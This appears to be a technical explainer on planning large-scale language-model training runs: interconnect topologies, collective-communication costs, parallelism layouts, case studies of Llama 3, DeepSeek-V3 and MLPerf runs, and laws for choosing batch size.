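The TPU's all-to-all bandwidth is a third of its link bandwidth because data in the cube travels three hops on average and uses a link for each hop. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the average is eight hops, and the all-to-all bandwidth falls to 0.15 TB/s.

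A ring collective has no such penalty, since each chip sends only to its neighbours. A TPU can run rings along all three dimensions at once and use all six links, so it should match or beat the NVL72 per chip. It can also do this across thousands of chips, a scale at which the GB200 has to use its much slower scale-out network. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives this as the reason Google kept the torus for training.

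Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models also need all-to-alls. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* counts about 120 in one forward pass of a 61-layer model, two for each MoE layer. Training adds a similar number in the backward pass. A switched rack suits this traffic as long as the experts fit within 72 GPUs. For its inference chip, the TPU 8i, Google replaced the torus with Boardfly, a design that reduces the longest path in a pod of about 1,000 chips from 16 hops to seven.

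Google builds its large tori from cubes of 64 chips and joins them with optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. An optical circuit switch keeps each connection in place until operators change it, whereas an ordinary switch reads each packet and chooses a path for it. Operators can change the connections between jobs, or during a run to bypass a failed chip. The switches also provide the links that wrap around the edges of the torus. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, says that slices smaller than a full cube usually lack these links, which typically doubles communication time. A small test on such a slice could therefore mislead a planner.

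### InfiniBand, Ethernet and multipath transport

Most scale-out networks for training use InfiniBand or Ethernet. Both can let a network card read and write GPU memory directly, a technique called RDMA (remote direct memory access). The Ethernet version is called RoCE. The time formula is the same for both, so the important difference is how much of its advertised bandwidth each network delivers when thousands of GPUs send at once.

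RDMA over Ethernet traditionally sends all the packets of a connection along one path, so that they arrive in order. If two large transfers share a link, each gets half the bandwidth, even if other links are idle. *OpenRDMA* (2026) explains that training is especially vulnerable because it produces bursts of traffic over relatively few connections and repeats the pattern at every step, so the same collision can recur.

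Multipath transport spreads the packets of each connection over many paths, so the receiving card must accept packets out of order and track which ones are missing. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) describes an open specification for doing this on ordinary Ethernet. If a packet is lost, the receiver can request only that packet, while the older method also resends every packet after it.

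The network's layout also affects communication time. Many data centres save money by giving the upper layers of switches less capacity than the machines below them could use. This works for web traffic, but in training all the machines send at once. With half the capacity at the top, the example's exchange could take 0.5 seconds instead of 0.25. StorageReview describes Google's Virgo network as a flat, two-layer design without this reduction.

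### Diminishing returns in the 2024 study

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* tested Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s. Utilisation fell in its fixed-batch runs and, more surprisingly, under weak scaling.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with FSDP and no model parallelism, giving each GPU two texts of 4,096 tokens. On small numbers of GPUs, communication overlapped fully with calculation and so added no time to training, but beyond 128 GPUs it no longer overlapped fully.

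| | From 128 to 2,048 H100s |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 16 times as many |
| Throughput per GPU | 37% lower |
| Total throughput | about 10 times as high |
| Power per GPU | from 658 W to 620 W |
| GPU energy per token | about 50% higher |

Power barely fell because a GPU that is waiting for data still uses almost as much electricity as one that is calculating.

FSDP caused much of the problem because it had to gather the weights from every GPU in the run, using rings whose latency grew with the number of GPUs. When the researchers added tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix over a few GPUs, the groups that exchanged weights became smaller. On 2,048 GPUs, this raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 W per GPU.

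### Why faster chips wait longer

The same study compared two generations of hardware, using the best layout it found for each. MFU was 59.7% on A100s and 40.8% on H100s. The H100 is about three times as fast at arithmetic but has only 1.5 times the NVLink bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth. Calculation therefore speeds up more than communication, so communication takes a larger share of each step and has less calculation to overlap with. If 0.25 seconds of a 4.75-second step is exposed communication, meaning it doesn't overlap with calculation, its share is about 5%. If the other 4.5 seconds shrink by half and the exposed time stays the same, its share rises to 10%.

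The table shows how many BF16 operations each GPU can do in the time it takes to send one byte. For Rubin's NVLink, it uses the higher of the two published figures, 1,800 GB/s.

| GPU | BF16 peak | NVLink, one way | Scale-out network | FLOP per byte, NVLink | FLOP per byte, scale-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 PFLOP/s | 300 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| H100 | 0.99 PFLOP/s | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2,200 | 20,000 |
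| GB200 | 2.5 PFLOP/s | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2,800 | 50,000 |
| Rubin | 4 PFLOP/s | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 2,200 | 20,000 |

From the A100 to the GB200, arithmetic became eight times as fast and the scale-out network only twice as fast. Rubin reverses much of this shift in BF16. But at its 4-bit peak, a Rubin GPU could do 175,000 operations per byte sent, so a run that makes good use of 4-bit arithmetic would again depend heavily on the network.

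The GB200 NVL72 keeps more traffic inside the rack, and off the slow scale-out network, by connecting 72 GPUs over NVLink. An eight-GPU H100 server has to use the scale-out network to send data to any GPU outside the server.

### Newer evidence

Later results suggest that the loss of efficiency is avoidable, at least up to a few thousand GPUs. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report tests on NVIDIA's own H100 cluster. MFU in BF16 stayed at around 54% for Llama 3 405B from 576 to 2,304 GPUs, and fell only from 54.5% to 53.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model between 64 and 2,048 GPUs. These runs were also weak scaling on H100s, but they combined data parallelism with model parallelism, and NVIDIA had spent a long time tuning the software. Over 2024, software improvements alone raised MFU from 34% to 54% on a 175-billion-parameter model. The results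 are probably close to the best an H100 cluster can do.

There is less evidence for rack-scale systems. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) tested the communication patterns of several training methods on a GB300 NVL72. Plain data parallelism fell to 80–85% efficiency on 32 to 64 GPUs, even though all the traffic stayed on NVLink. FSDP and a mix of data and pipeline parallelism kept their efficiency. On an eight-GPU A100 server, every method tested stayed above 99%. Raffi and colleagues suggest that the GB300's much faster arithmetic left too little computation time to hide the all-reduce. That would fit the 2024 study's explanation, though the rack test also used more GPUs.

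The absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. The benchmark simulated calculation by pausing for as long as it would take at the chip's theoretical peak speed. Real calculation is slower, so more of the communication can overlap with it. On one server of another supercomputer, a real PyTorch run took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark.

Raffi and colleagues also found that FSDP spent the smallest share of its time on communication, while the 2024 study found that it scaled badly. The difference comes mostly from group size. Raffi and colleagues divided the weights among groups of eight GPUs, while the 2024 study divided them among all the GPUs. With groups of eight, the rings for gathering weights stayed short however many groups there were.

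The hardware trend behind the 2024 study is therefore real, but the study's 37% loss applies to one layout, so a plan shouldn't treat it as a general penalty for scale. None of these tests covers 8,192 GB200s, so the example's 40% MFU is still an assumption.

### Finding the cause of slow communication

Engineers can tell a latency limit from a bandwidth limit by timing the same collective at two message sizes. Suppose an all-reduce over 128 GPUs takes 2.5 milliseconds for 50 MB and 3.5 milliseconds for 100 MB. The extra 50 MB added 1.0 millisecond, so sending the first 50 MB also took about 1.0 millisecond, and the remaining 1.5 milliseconds is latency. If doubling the message size had doubled the time, bandwidth would be the limit.

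Changing the number of GPUs gives a second check on whether latency or bandwidth limits a ring. With the same message size per GPU, doubling the number of GPUs roughly doubles the time if latency is the limit, but barely changes it if bandwidth is.

Larger buckets, smaller groups and trees all reduce the time lost to latency. NCCL also has a low-latency mode that cuts the delay per hop from 6 microseconds to 1, but it reaches only 25–50% of peak bandwidth, so it suits small messages. If bandwidth is the limit, the run has to send fewer bytes or use more of its links' capacity. Singh and colleagues found that one library sent all its traffic through a single network card on a server with four. Its all-gathers took about four times as long as those of a library that used all four cards.

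A ring can exchange data only as fast as its slowest link. If one link in the example drops to half speed, the exchange takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.25 for all 128 GPUs in that ring, and the rest of the machine waits for them. If none of the extra time overlaps with calculation, every step takes 5.0 seconds and the run finishes almost three days late. Because the other GPUs in the ring also wait, they can look just as slow as the two connected by the bad link.

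The pattern of step times and the moment each GPU enters the collective help to narrow down the cause.

| What engineers see | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is longer by about the same amount | A slow link or card, or a repeated collision | Measure the bandwidth between pairs of servers |
| Some steps are much longer than others, at irregular times | Congestion, perhaps from other jobs | Compare with other traffic, and repeat the test on an otherwise idle network |
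| One GPU regularly enters the collective late | Slow calculation or late data on that GPU | Check its clock speed, temperature and CPU |
| All GPUs enter together but the collective is slow | The network or the collective algorithm | Time the collective at two message sizes |

A collision can look like a faulty cable because the same transfers share the same link at every step. Moving the job to different servers helps to tell them apart. A damaged cable or card stays slow for the next job that uses it, while a collision usually disappears when the connections take different paths.

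## Dividing the model over the machine

The worked example splits each copy of its model over 64 GPUs and keeps 128 copies. Other divisions would also fit in memory, but the GPUs would send different amounts of data over different links, and they can overlap some kinds of traffic with calculation more easily than others. There are six common ways to divide the work, and most large runs combine several of them.

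| Form | What it divides | Communication | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | All-reduce of gradients | Once per step |
| Fully sharded data | The batch, weights, gradients and optimiser state | All-gather of weights, reduce-scatter of gradients | At every layer |
| Tensor | Each weight matrix | All-gather and reduce-scatter of activations | Around attention and around the block after it, in every layer |
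| Pipeline | The layers | Messages between neighbouring stages | Once per micro-batch and stage, in each pass |
| Context | Each text | All-gather of attention's keys and values | At every attention calculation |
| Expert | The experts of an MoE model | Two all-to-alls | At every MoE layer, in each pass |

### Data parallelism

Suppose a chip holds P weights, has a peak speed of C FLOP/s, and passes t tokens through its weights in a step. The backward pass needs 4Pt FLOP, so it takes 4Pt/C seconds. The gradients take 2P bytes in BF16, and in an all-reduce the chip sends almost twice that, which takes 4P/W seconds at a one-way bandwidth of W. The backward pass is long enough to hide the exchange if

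t > C/W

The number of weights cancels out, so a larger model doesn't help. On a GB200, C/W is about 2,800 for NVLink and 25,000 for the example's scale-out network at 100 GB/s.

If the example used only data parallelism, and memory were not a limit, a hierarchical all-reduce could use all the network cards in a rack at once. NVLink would then be the bottleneck, and each GPU would need 2,800 tokens. It has only 1,950, so the batch would have to grow from 16 million tokens to 23 million. How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold at 2,475 tokens for H100s in servers of eight. By that threshold, Llama 3's 16,000 H100s would have needed a batch of 40 million tokens, but Meta used 16 million.

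With 64 GPUs per copy, the condition is much easier to meet. All 125,000 of a copy's tokens pass through each GPU's share of the weights, so t is five times the scale-out threshold of 25,000. But the formula overstates how much of the exchange can be hidden in runs with micro-batches, because the exchange can overlap only with the last micro-batch's backward pass.

MoE models need many more tokens per chip, because each token uses only a few experts but the chips have to sum the gradients of all of them. For a model with 128 experts that sends each token to four, the threshold rises 32-fold, to 79,200 tokens per H100.

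Data parallelism is the easiest form to program, leaves the matrices whole and exchanges gradients only once per step. It therefore tolerates a slow network better than the other forms, as long as each copy of the model has enough tokens to process.

### Fully sharded data parallelism

Fully sharded data parallelism has the same threshold. In the forward pass, a chip does 2Pt FLOP and gathers 2P bytes of weights. In the backward pass, it does 4Pt FLOP, gathers the weights again and reduce-scatters the gradients, for a total of 4P bytes. In both passes, computation takes longer than communication when t > C/W.

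But the chip fetches the weights again for every micro-batch, so t counts only the tokens in one micro-batch. In the example, t is 8,192, a third of the scale-out threshold, so fetching the weights would take three times as long as the arithmetic at peak speed. Runs with pipelines therefore usually divide only the optimiser state, as in ZeRO stage 1.

Full sharding without a pipeline is attractive for dense models of moderate size because it saves memory with few changes to the model's code. Hugging Face suggests sharding across at most 512 GPUs to limit latency.

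### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs multiply the same tokens by different parts of a matrix. For a block with two matrices, each GPU takes some columns of the first and the matching rows of the second, so it can apply both without exchanging data in between. An all-gather before the block gives every GPU the full inputs, and a reduce-scatter afterwards adds up their partial outputs. Attention works similarly, with each GPU taking some of the heads.

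For n GPUs, t tokens, a model of width h and a block of inner width f, the forward arithmetic takes 4thf/(nC) seconds. The two collectives move about 4th bytes per GPU, which takes 4th/W. The arithmetic takes longer if

f/n > C/W

The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch doesn't raise the limit on GPUs. The example model has an inner width of 53,248, which allows about 19 GPUs on NVLink but only two on the scale-out network. Llama's blocks have a third matrix, which raises both limits by about half.

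These limits assume that the GPUs can overlap communication with arithmetic, which is difficult here because the next multiplication depends on the result of the communication. With eight GPUs sharing each matrix, the example's tensor traffic takes about 0.5 seconds per step on NVLink, but would take 4.5 seconds on the scale-out network, almost as long as the whole step.

Tensor parallelism is still useful because it lets more chips work on a small batch. Fully sharded data parallelism moves weights, while tensor parallelism moves activations, which shrink as each chip gets fewer tokens. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a TPU v5p needs about 850 tokens per chip with full sharding alone but only about 100 with the best mix of the two. For 64 chips, a batch of 48,000 tokens and an inner width of 32,768, the best mix is roughly 16-way full sharding and 4-way tensor parallelism.

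### Pipeline parallelism

A pipeline sends little data between GPUs. In the example, a GPU sends 34 MB per micro-batch at each stage boundary, which takes 0.3 milliseconds at 100 GB/s, while the forward pass of one stage takes about 0.1 seconds. Even a stage with a single layer would spend about eight times as long computing its output as sending it, so communication almost never limits a pipeline's speed.

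The main cost is idle time. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage needs one unit of time for the forward and backward passes of a micro-batch. Each stage works for m units. But the last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to reach it, and the first stage has to wait for the last gradients to come back. Together these waits make the step last m + p − 1 units, so each stage is idle for a fraction

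(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With eight stages and 15 micro-batches, the idle share is 7/22, or 32%. The example's GPUs would be idle for 1.5 of the 4.75 seconds. With 60 micro-batches, the idle share would be 10%, but at a fixed batch size there aren't enough texts to make that many.

One remedy is to give each GPU several short, separate groups of layers instead of one long group. Each micro-batch then passes through the pipeline several times, and the first and last stages spend less time idle at the start and end. With v groups per GPU, the idle share falls to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1), or about 10% with four groups in the example. This requires four times as many messages, but they still take little time to send.

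Another remedy splits the backward pass in two. The previous stage is waiting for the gradients of a layer's inputs, but nothing needs the weight gradients until the update. A "zero-bubble" schedule therefore calculates the input gradients first and leaves the weight gradients for times when the device would otherwise be idle.

Pipelines work well across slow links and divide the weights without making the matrices smaller. They also make the program more complicated, and the whole pipeline can run only as fast as its slowest stage. In the example, 126 layers don't divide evenly among eight stages, so six would have 16 layers and two would have 15.

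### Context parallelism

When a single text is too long for one GPU's memory, context parallelism gives each GPU part of it. The GPUs then need to communicate only for attention, because it uses keys and values from earlier parts of the text.

The example model has eight sets of keys and values, which take 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. In groups of up to about 560 GPUs on NVLink, or 60 on the scale-out network, the layer's forward arithmetic takes longer than gathering the keys and values, even without counting attention's comparisons. Longer texts increase the ratio of arithmetic to communication, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while the data to gather grows only in proportion to it.

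Some systems pass keys and values around a ring while the GPUs calculate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a simpler method, in which Meta gathered all the keys and values first, without overlapping the transfer with the calculation. For texts of 131,072 tokens, the gather would take about 1.3 milliseconds per layer at 50 GB/s, compared with at least 11 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The simpler method also made it easier to stop tokens in one document from attending to another.

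Later tokens have more earlier tokens to compare with, so an even split would overload the GPU that held the end of the text. Meta instead cut each text into twice as many pieces as there were GPUs and gave one GPU the first and last pieces, another the second and second-to-last, and so on.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training library, recommends context parallelism for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more. Its overhead usually outweighs the benefit for texts under 4,000 tokens.

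### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. One all-to-all sends each token's activations to the GPUs that hold its experts, and a second returns the results.

For a gated expert with three matrices and inner width f, each token needs 6hf FLOP in the forward pass and moves 4h bytes in BF16, half to the expert and half back. The arithmetic takes longer than the communication if f is greater than about two thirds of C/W. On a GB200, this requires an inner width of at least 1,850 on NVLink or 16,700 on the scale-out network. DeepSeek-V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, which is just wide enough for NVLink but about eight times too narrow for the scale-out network. Running attention and other work at the same time can hide some of the remaining communication time.

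The technical note *expert parallelism* puts DeepSeek-V3's traffic at 54 GB per GPU for one forward pass, before any reduction measures. This includes the 32,640 sets of activations that a GPU sends out in each layer and the results that come back. Moving 54 GB takes 1.1 seconds at 50 GB/s and 0.06 seconds at 900 GB/s.

Expert parallelism works better than the alternatives for most MoE models because it keeps each expert whole and sends it tokens from many GPUs. Suppose 64 GPUs each process 4,096 tokens, and each token uses eight of 256 experts. If every GPU held all the experts, each copy of an expert would receive an average of only 128 tokens, too few for a GB200 to be compute-bound. If the experts are spread over the 64 GPUs instead, each one receives an average of 8,192.

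Older software formed expert groups only within the data-parallel dimension, so a run with eight data-parallel groups could spread its experts over at most eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Parallel Folding removes this limit by letting the same GPUs form different groups for attention and for the experts. For example, if 256 GPUs are divided into four pipeline stages, attention can use 4-way tensor, 2-way context and 8-way data parallelism, while the experts in each stage spread over all 64 of its GPUs.

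### Choosing a layout

The model must first fit in memory. The traffic that is hardest to overlap with computation should then go on the fastest links. Tensor parallelism therefore comes first, together with expert parallelism in an MoE model, followed by context and pipeline parallelism. Any remaining chips hold more copies of the model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* advises using as little model parallelism as memory allows, and tests by Fujii and colleagues also suggested this.

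In the example, tensor and pipeline traffic stay within a rack, and only gradients travel over the scale-out network. Each copy of the model uses 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, so the run needs 128 racks rather than the 114 it would need if every GPU were used.

The planners could also use four pipeline stages instead of eight. Each GPU would then need about 132 GB, within the 149 GB safety limit from the memory estimates. The idle share would fall only from 32% to 29%, because the machine would hold 256 copies of the model, each with half as many micro-batches. Each GPU would also have twice as many gradients to exchange. The two layouts probably differ by only about a tenth of a second per step, too little to choose between them without a test.

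Fast links connect all the chips in a TPU pod, so planners often don't need pipeline parallelism. How To Scale Your Model suggests full sharding and tensor parallelism within a pod and plain data parallelism between pods. For a TPU v5p, this works if each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step.

### Azure's run on 8,192 GB200s

azinheidarshenas (2026), in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*, describes a run with the same model and number of GPUs as the worked example. It was an entry in MLPerf, a set of public benchmarks that measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Azure's machine trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in just over seven minutes in June 2026.

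The run used 64 GPUs in each of 128 racks. Azure's engineers put tensor, context and pipeline traffic on NVLink and sent gradients over a multipath Ethernet network at 100 GB/s per GPU. Communication between racks accounted for only about 20 milliseconds, or 1.6%, of each 1.27-second step because the rest overlapped with computation. If each copy of the model filled one rack and used BF16 gradients, the all-reduce would take about 0.25 seconds, so more than 90% of it would have overlapped with computation.

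The post is inconsistent about the pipeline, placing it first on NVLink and later on the scale-out network. This has little effect on the result, because pipeline messages are small enough for either.

Azure also reports 99.8% weak scaling efficiency, but it compares only 7,168 GPUs with 8,192. The larger machine was slightly faster, at 1.2712 seconds per step against 1.2734, so the efficiency was actually 100.2%. The timing formula for a ring all-reduce predicts almost no change, because going from 112 racks to 128 adds only 32 rounds, or about 0.2 milliseconds at 6 microseconds each, and the amount of data each GPU sends barely changes.

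The result is good evidence that the last 16 racks caused no new congestion. It doesn't show how much efficiency a run loses when it grows from one rack to 128. Measuring that would need a test that starts with a much smaller machine. The 20 milliseconds of exposed communication is better evidence that the large machine worked well.

The 1.27-second step also can't replace the example's 4.75-second step. Even at their full BF16 peak, 8,192 GB200s could process only 10.7 million tokens in 1.27 seconds, so Azure must have used a smaller batch, a lower-precision format or both. The seven-minute benchmark had at most about 330 steps, compared with 975,000 in the example, so it is little evidence of how the machine would perform over several weeks.

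### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Two production runs from 2024 show how much a layout depends on the available links. The table also includes NVIDIA's later benchmark layouts for DeepSeek-V3. For MoE models, the last column counts groups of GPUs that together hold all the experts.

| Run | GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Expert | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 H100s | 8 | 1 | 16 | none | 64 |
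| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 8 | 1 | 16 | none | 128 |
| Llama 3 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100s | 8 | 16 | 16 | none | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 1,024 H100s | 2 | 1 | 8 | 64 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 256 GB200s | 1 | 1 | 4 | 64 | 1 |

Meta kept tensor parallelism inside servers of eight GPUs and made data parallelism the outermost level. This suited its network, which had full bandwidth within pods of 3,072 GPUs but only a seventh of it between pods.

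When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Each copy of the model had 16 texts per step instead of 32, which left less work to fill its pipeline. If each GPU ran its roughly eight layers as eight separate groups, the formula for idle time predicts that GPUs were idle 5.5% of the time before the change and 10.5% after. That would lower MFU by about 5% in relative terms, close to the drop Meta measured, though Meta doesn't say how many groups it used.

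DeepSeek had slower links because it used H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Their NVLink bandwidth was 400 GB/s in both directions together, instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists practical speeds of about 160 GB/s each way for NVLink and 40 GB/s for each network card. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), saving memory carefully made this possible.

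The experts in each layer were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and their all-to-alls took about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek changed the model to reduce this traffic. Each token used eight experts, which could have been in eight different servers, but the router was limited to four servers per token. A token crossed the slower network between servers once for each server it was sent to, and NVLink then forwarded it to the right GPUs. Sending activations to the experts in FP8 also halved the traffic in that direction.

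DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule hid the remaining traffic by pairing the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that one calculated while the other used the network. Micro-batches also entered the pipeline from both ends. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an ordinary schedule with 16 stages leaves each GPU idle for the time of 45 forward passes per step, while DualPipe leaves it idle for about 14. An existing zero-bubble schedule would have cut the idle time to 15, so DualPipe's main advantage was hiding the all-to-alls.

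This required each GPU to store a second copy of the weights and to use up to 20 of its 132 cores for communication instead of arithmetic. DeepSeek has asked chipmakers for separate hardware to handle the communication.

### Mixture-of-experts runs in 2026

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 368 TFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 H100s and at 1,048 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB200s, both in FP8. On the H100s, the experts were divided among 64 GPUs in eight servers. All-to-all communication would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software, so NVIDIA had to overlap it with computation. On the GB200s, the 64 GPUs fit in one rack, which made the overlap unnecessary. The GB200's larger memory also allowed a pipeline half as long.

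The GB200's next bottleneck was the CPU, which could not launch kernels fast enough. In BF16, the GB200s reached 857 TFLOP/s, so FP8 made them only 22% faster even though FP8 doubles their peak throughput. Both tests forced the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert, which is not guaranteed in a real run.

NVIDIA describes a much larger run from June 2026, in which 8,192 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 to its MLPerf target in 2.02 minutes. NVIDIA's engineers recorded the whole training step as a single CUDA graph, which removed CPU delays. They also overlapped nearly all of the all-to-all traffic with calculation once the pipeline was full, which improved performance by 8%. Like Azure's run, this one was too short to test reliability, but it shows that expert parallelism can work on thousands of GPUs with most of its traffic overlapped with calculation.

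### Signs of a poor layout

In a profiler's timeline, idle time from a pipeline forms a staircase because later stages start late and earlier ones wait for the last gradients to return. To confirm the cause, engineers can run a few steps with twice as many micro-batches. In the example, this would cut the idle share from 32% to 19% and raise throughput by about 19%. If the gaps instead recur at every micro-batch on all stages but one, the remaining stage has too much work. The output layer is a common cause because the last stage runs it in addition to its ordinary layers. In its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, NVIDIA reduced the imbalance between stages to under 1%, which improved performance by 4%.

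All-to-all exchanges that don't overlap with computation leave two gaps in every MoE layer. On servers with eight GPUs, these gaps can take 30–50% of the step. The network may be slow, or the other GPUs may be waiting for one that holds a popular expert. A short test that sends every expert the same number of tokens distinguishes the two causes, because the gaps shrink if uneven routing was responsible.

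If the matrices are too small, the GPUs' throughput is low even though they look busy, and there may be no gaps in their activity. Splitting a DeepSeek-V3 expert over eight GPUs would leave each with a slice only 256 numbers wide. Even with 8,192 tokens, the slice's arithmetic intensity would be about 240 FLOP per byte, which is below the GB200's 312. The whole expert's would be 1,330. This is rarely a problem for dense models as large as the example. An eighth of one of the example's largest matrices is still 6,656 numbers wide, and its intensity is about 3,000.

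## Choosing a batch size and an optimiser

If the planners of the example run double the number of model copies, they also have to double the batch, from 16 million to 32 million tokens, to keep every GPU as busy as before. How much the extra GPUs shorten the run then depends on how much more the model learns from each step with the larger batch.

### Noise in the gradient

The gradient from a batch is an average over its examples. It estimates the gradient over all possible text, and the estimate is noisy because the batch is only a sample. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this helps. A noisy gradient calls for a shorter step, since a long one may overshoot. If the optimiser always takes the best step length, the expected fall in the loss is

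ΔL = ΔL_max ÷ (1 + B_noise/B)

Here ΔL_max is the fall in loss that the true gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

If a model has one weight, and the true slope is 1 but the slopes from single examples have a standard deviation of 10 around it, the noise scale is 100. A batch of 10 examples then gives 9% of the possible improvement per step, a batch of 100 gives 50%, and a batch of 1,000 gives 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size makes each step 5.5 times as useful, while the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

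Over a whole run, this becomes a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples needed with a tiny one. The critical batch size is E_min ÷ S_min. The table uses assumed values of 1,000 for S_min and 100,000 for E_min, so the critical batch size is 100.

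| Batch | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch ten times larger needs 45% fewer steps but 5.5 times as many examples.

The derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and the simple form of the noise scale also assumes a loss that curves equally in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues still found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, on tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. It is a much worse predictor for language models trained with Adam. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise scale of two models was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch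 size measured by experiment. Direct measurements are therefore a better basis for planning.

### How the critical batch size grows

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and separated the effects of model size and data. With the data fixed at 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size barely rose with model size, growing as the 0.087 power of the number of parameters. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, it grew roughly as the 0.47 power of the number of tokens.

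Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached nearly the same exponent with different data, longer texts and another learning-rate schedule. Their law for a run on D tokens is

critical batch size = 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens

The usable batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times the data allows about twice the batch size. Two separate set-ups agree on this exponent, which is good evidence for it.

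In their results for a 610-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens, ignoring the limit raised the loss. The best batch size, about 0.5 million tokens, gave a loss of 2.563. A batch of 4 million tokens gave 2.637, and a batch of 16.5 million, close to the example's, gave 2.891.

Researchers have also fitted laws for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) replaces the data term in the usual loss formula with one term for batch size and another for the number of steps. The optimal batch size then grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.566. The table shows the batch sizes that several of these laws predict for the example's 15.6 trillion tokens.

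| Law | What it predicts | Batch, million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Batch that needs twice the minimum data | 120 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Batch that needs 20% more than the minimum | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch that needs 20% more than the minimum | 36 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal batch | 7 |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch | 20 |
| DeepSeek, 2024, as converted by Schaipp | Optimal batch | 103 |

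All of these are long extrapolations. The example uses more than 150 times as many tokens as a 3.3-billion-parameter run that Bergsma and colleagues used to check their predictions. Fits can also be fragile. When Schaipp fitted the optimal batch directly and left out the largest runs, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47, which would halve the prediction for the example. Still, 16 million tokens looks like a sensible choice under most of these laws.

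Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at different points in a training run. They continued training from checkpoints of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. It started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. By this stricter test, the example's batch would be close to the limit.

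The growth early in training suggests starting with a small batch. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, doubling the batch twice, and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, also recommend increasing the batch during the run. They found that the classic trade-off between steps and examples doesn't fit runs that use the now common schedule of holding the learning rate constant for most of training and lowering it at the end.

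Other settings have to change with the batch size. Merrill and colleagues multiplied Adam's learning rate by the square root of two whenever they doubled the batch size. Bergsma and colleagues got better results in most of their tests by keeping the learning rate fixed and increasing weight decay in proportion to the batch size. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

### Doubling the example's machine

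The trade-off formula shows what a larger machine would gain with a critical batch size of 120 million tokens. The table assumes that each GPU does the same amount of work per step, so a step still takes 4.75 seconds, and that every run reaches the same loss.

| GPUs | Batch, tokens | Tokens needed | Steps | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 16 million | 15.6 trillion | 975,000 | 54 | 10.5 million |
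| 16,384 | 32 million | 17.4 trillion | 545,000 | 30 | 11.8 million |
| 32,768 | 64 million | 21.1 trillion | 330,000 | 18 | 14.3 million |
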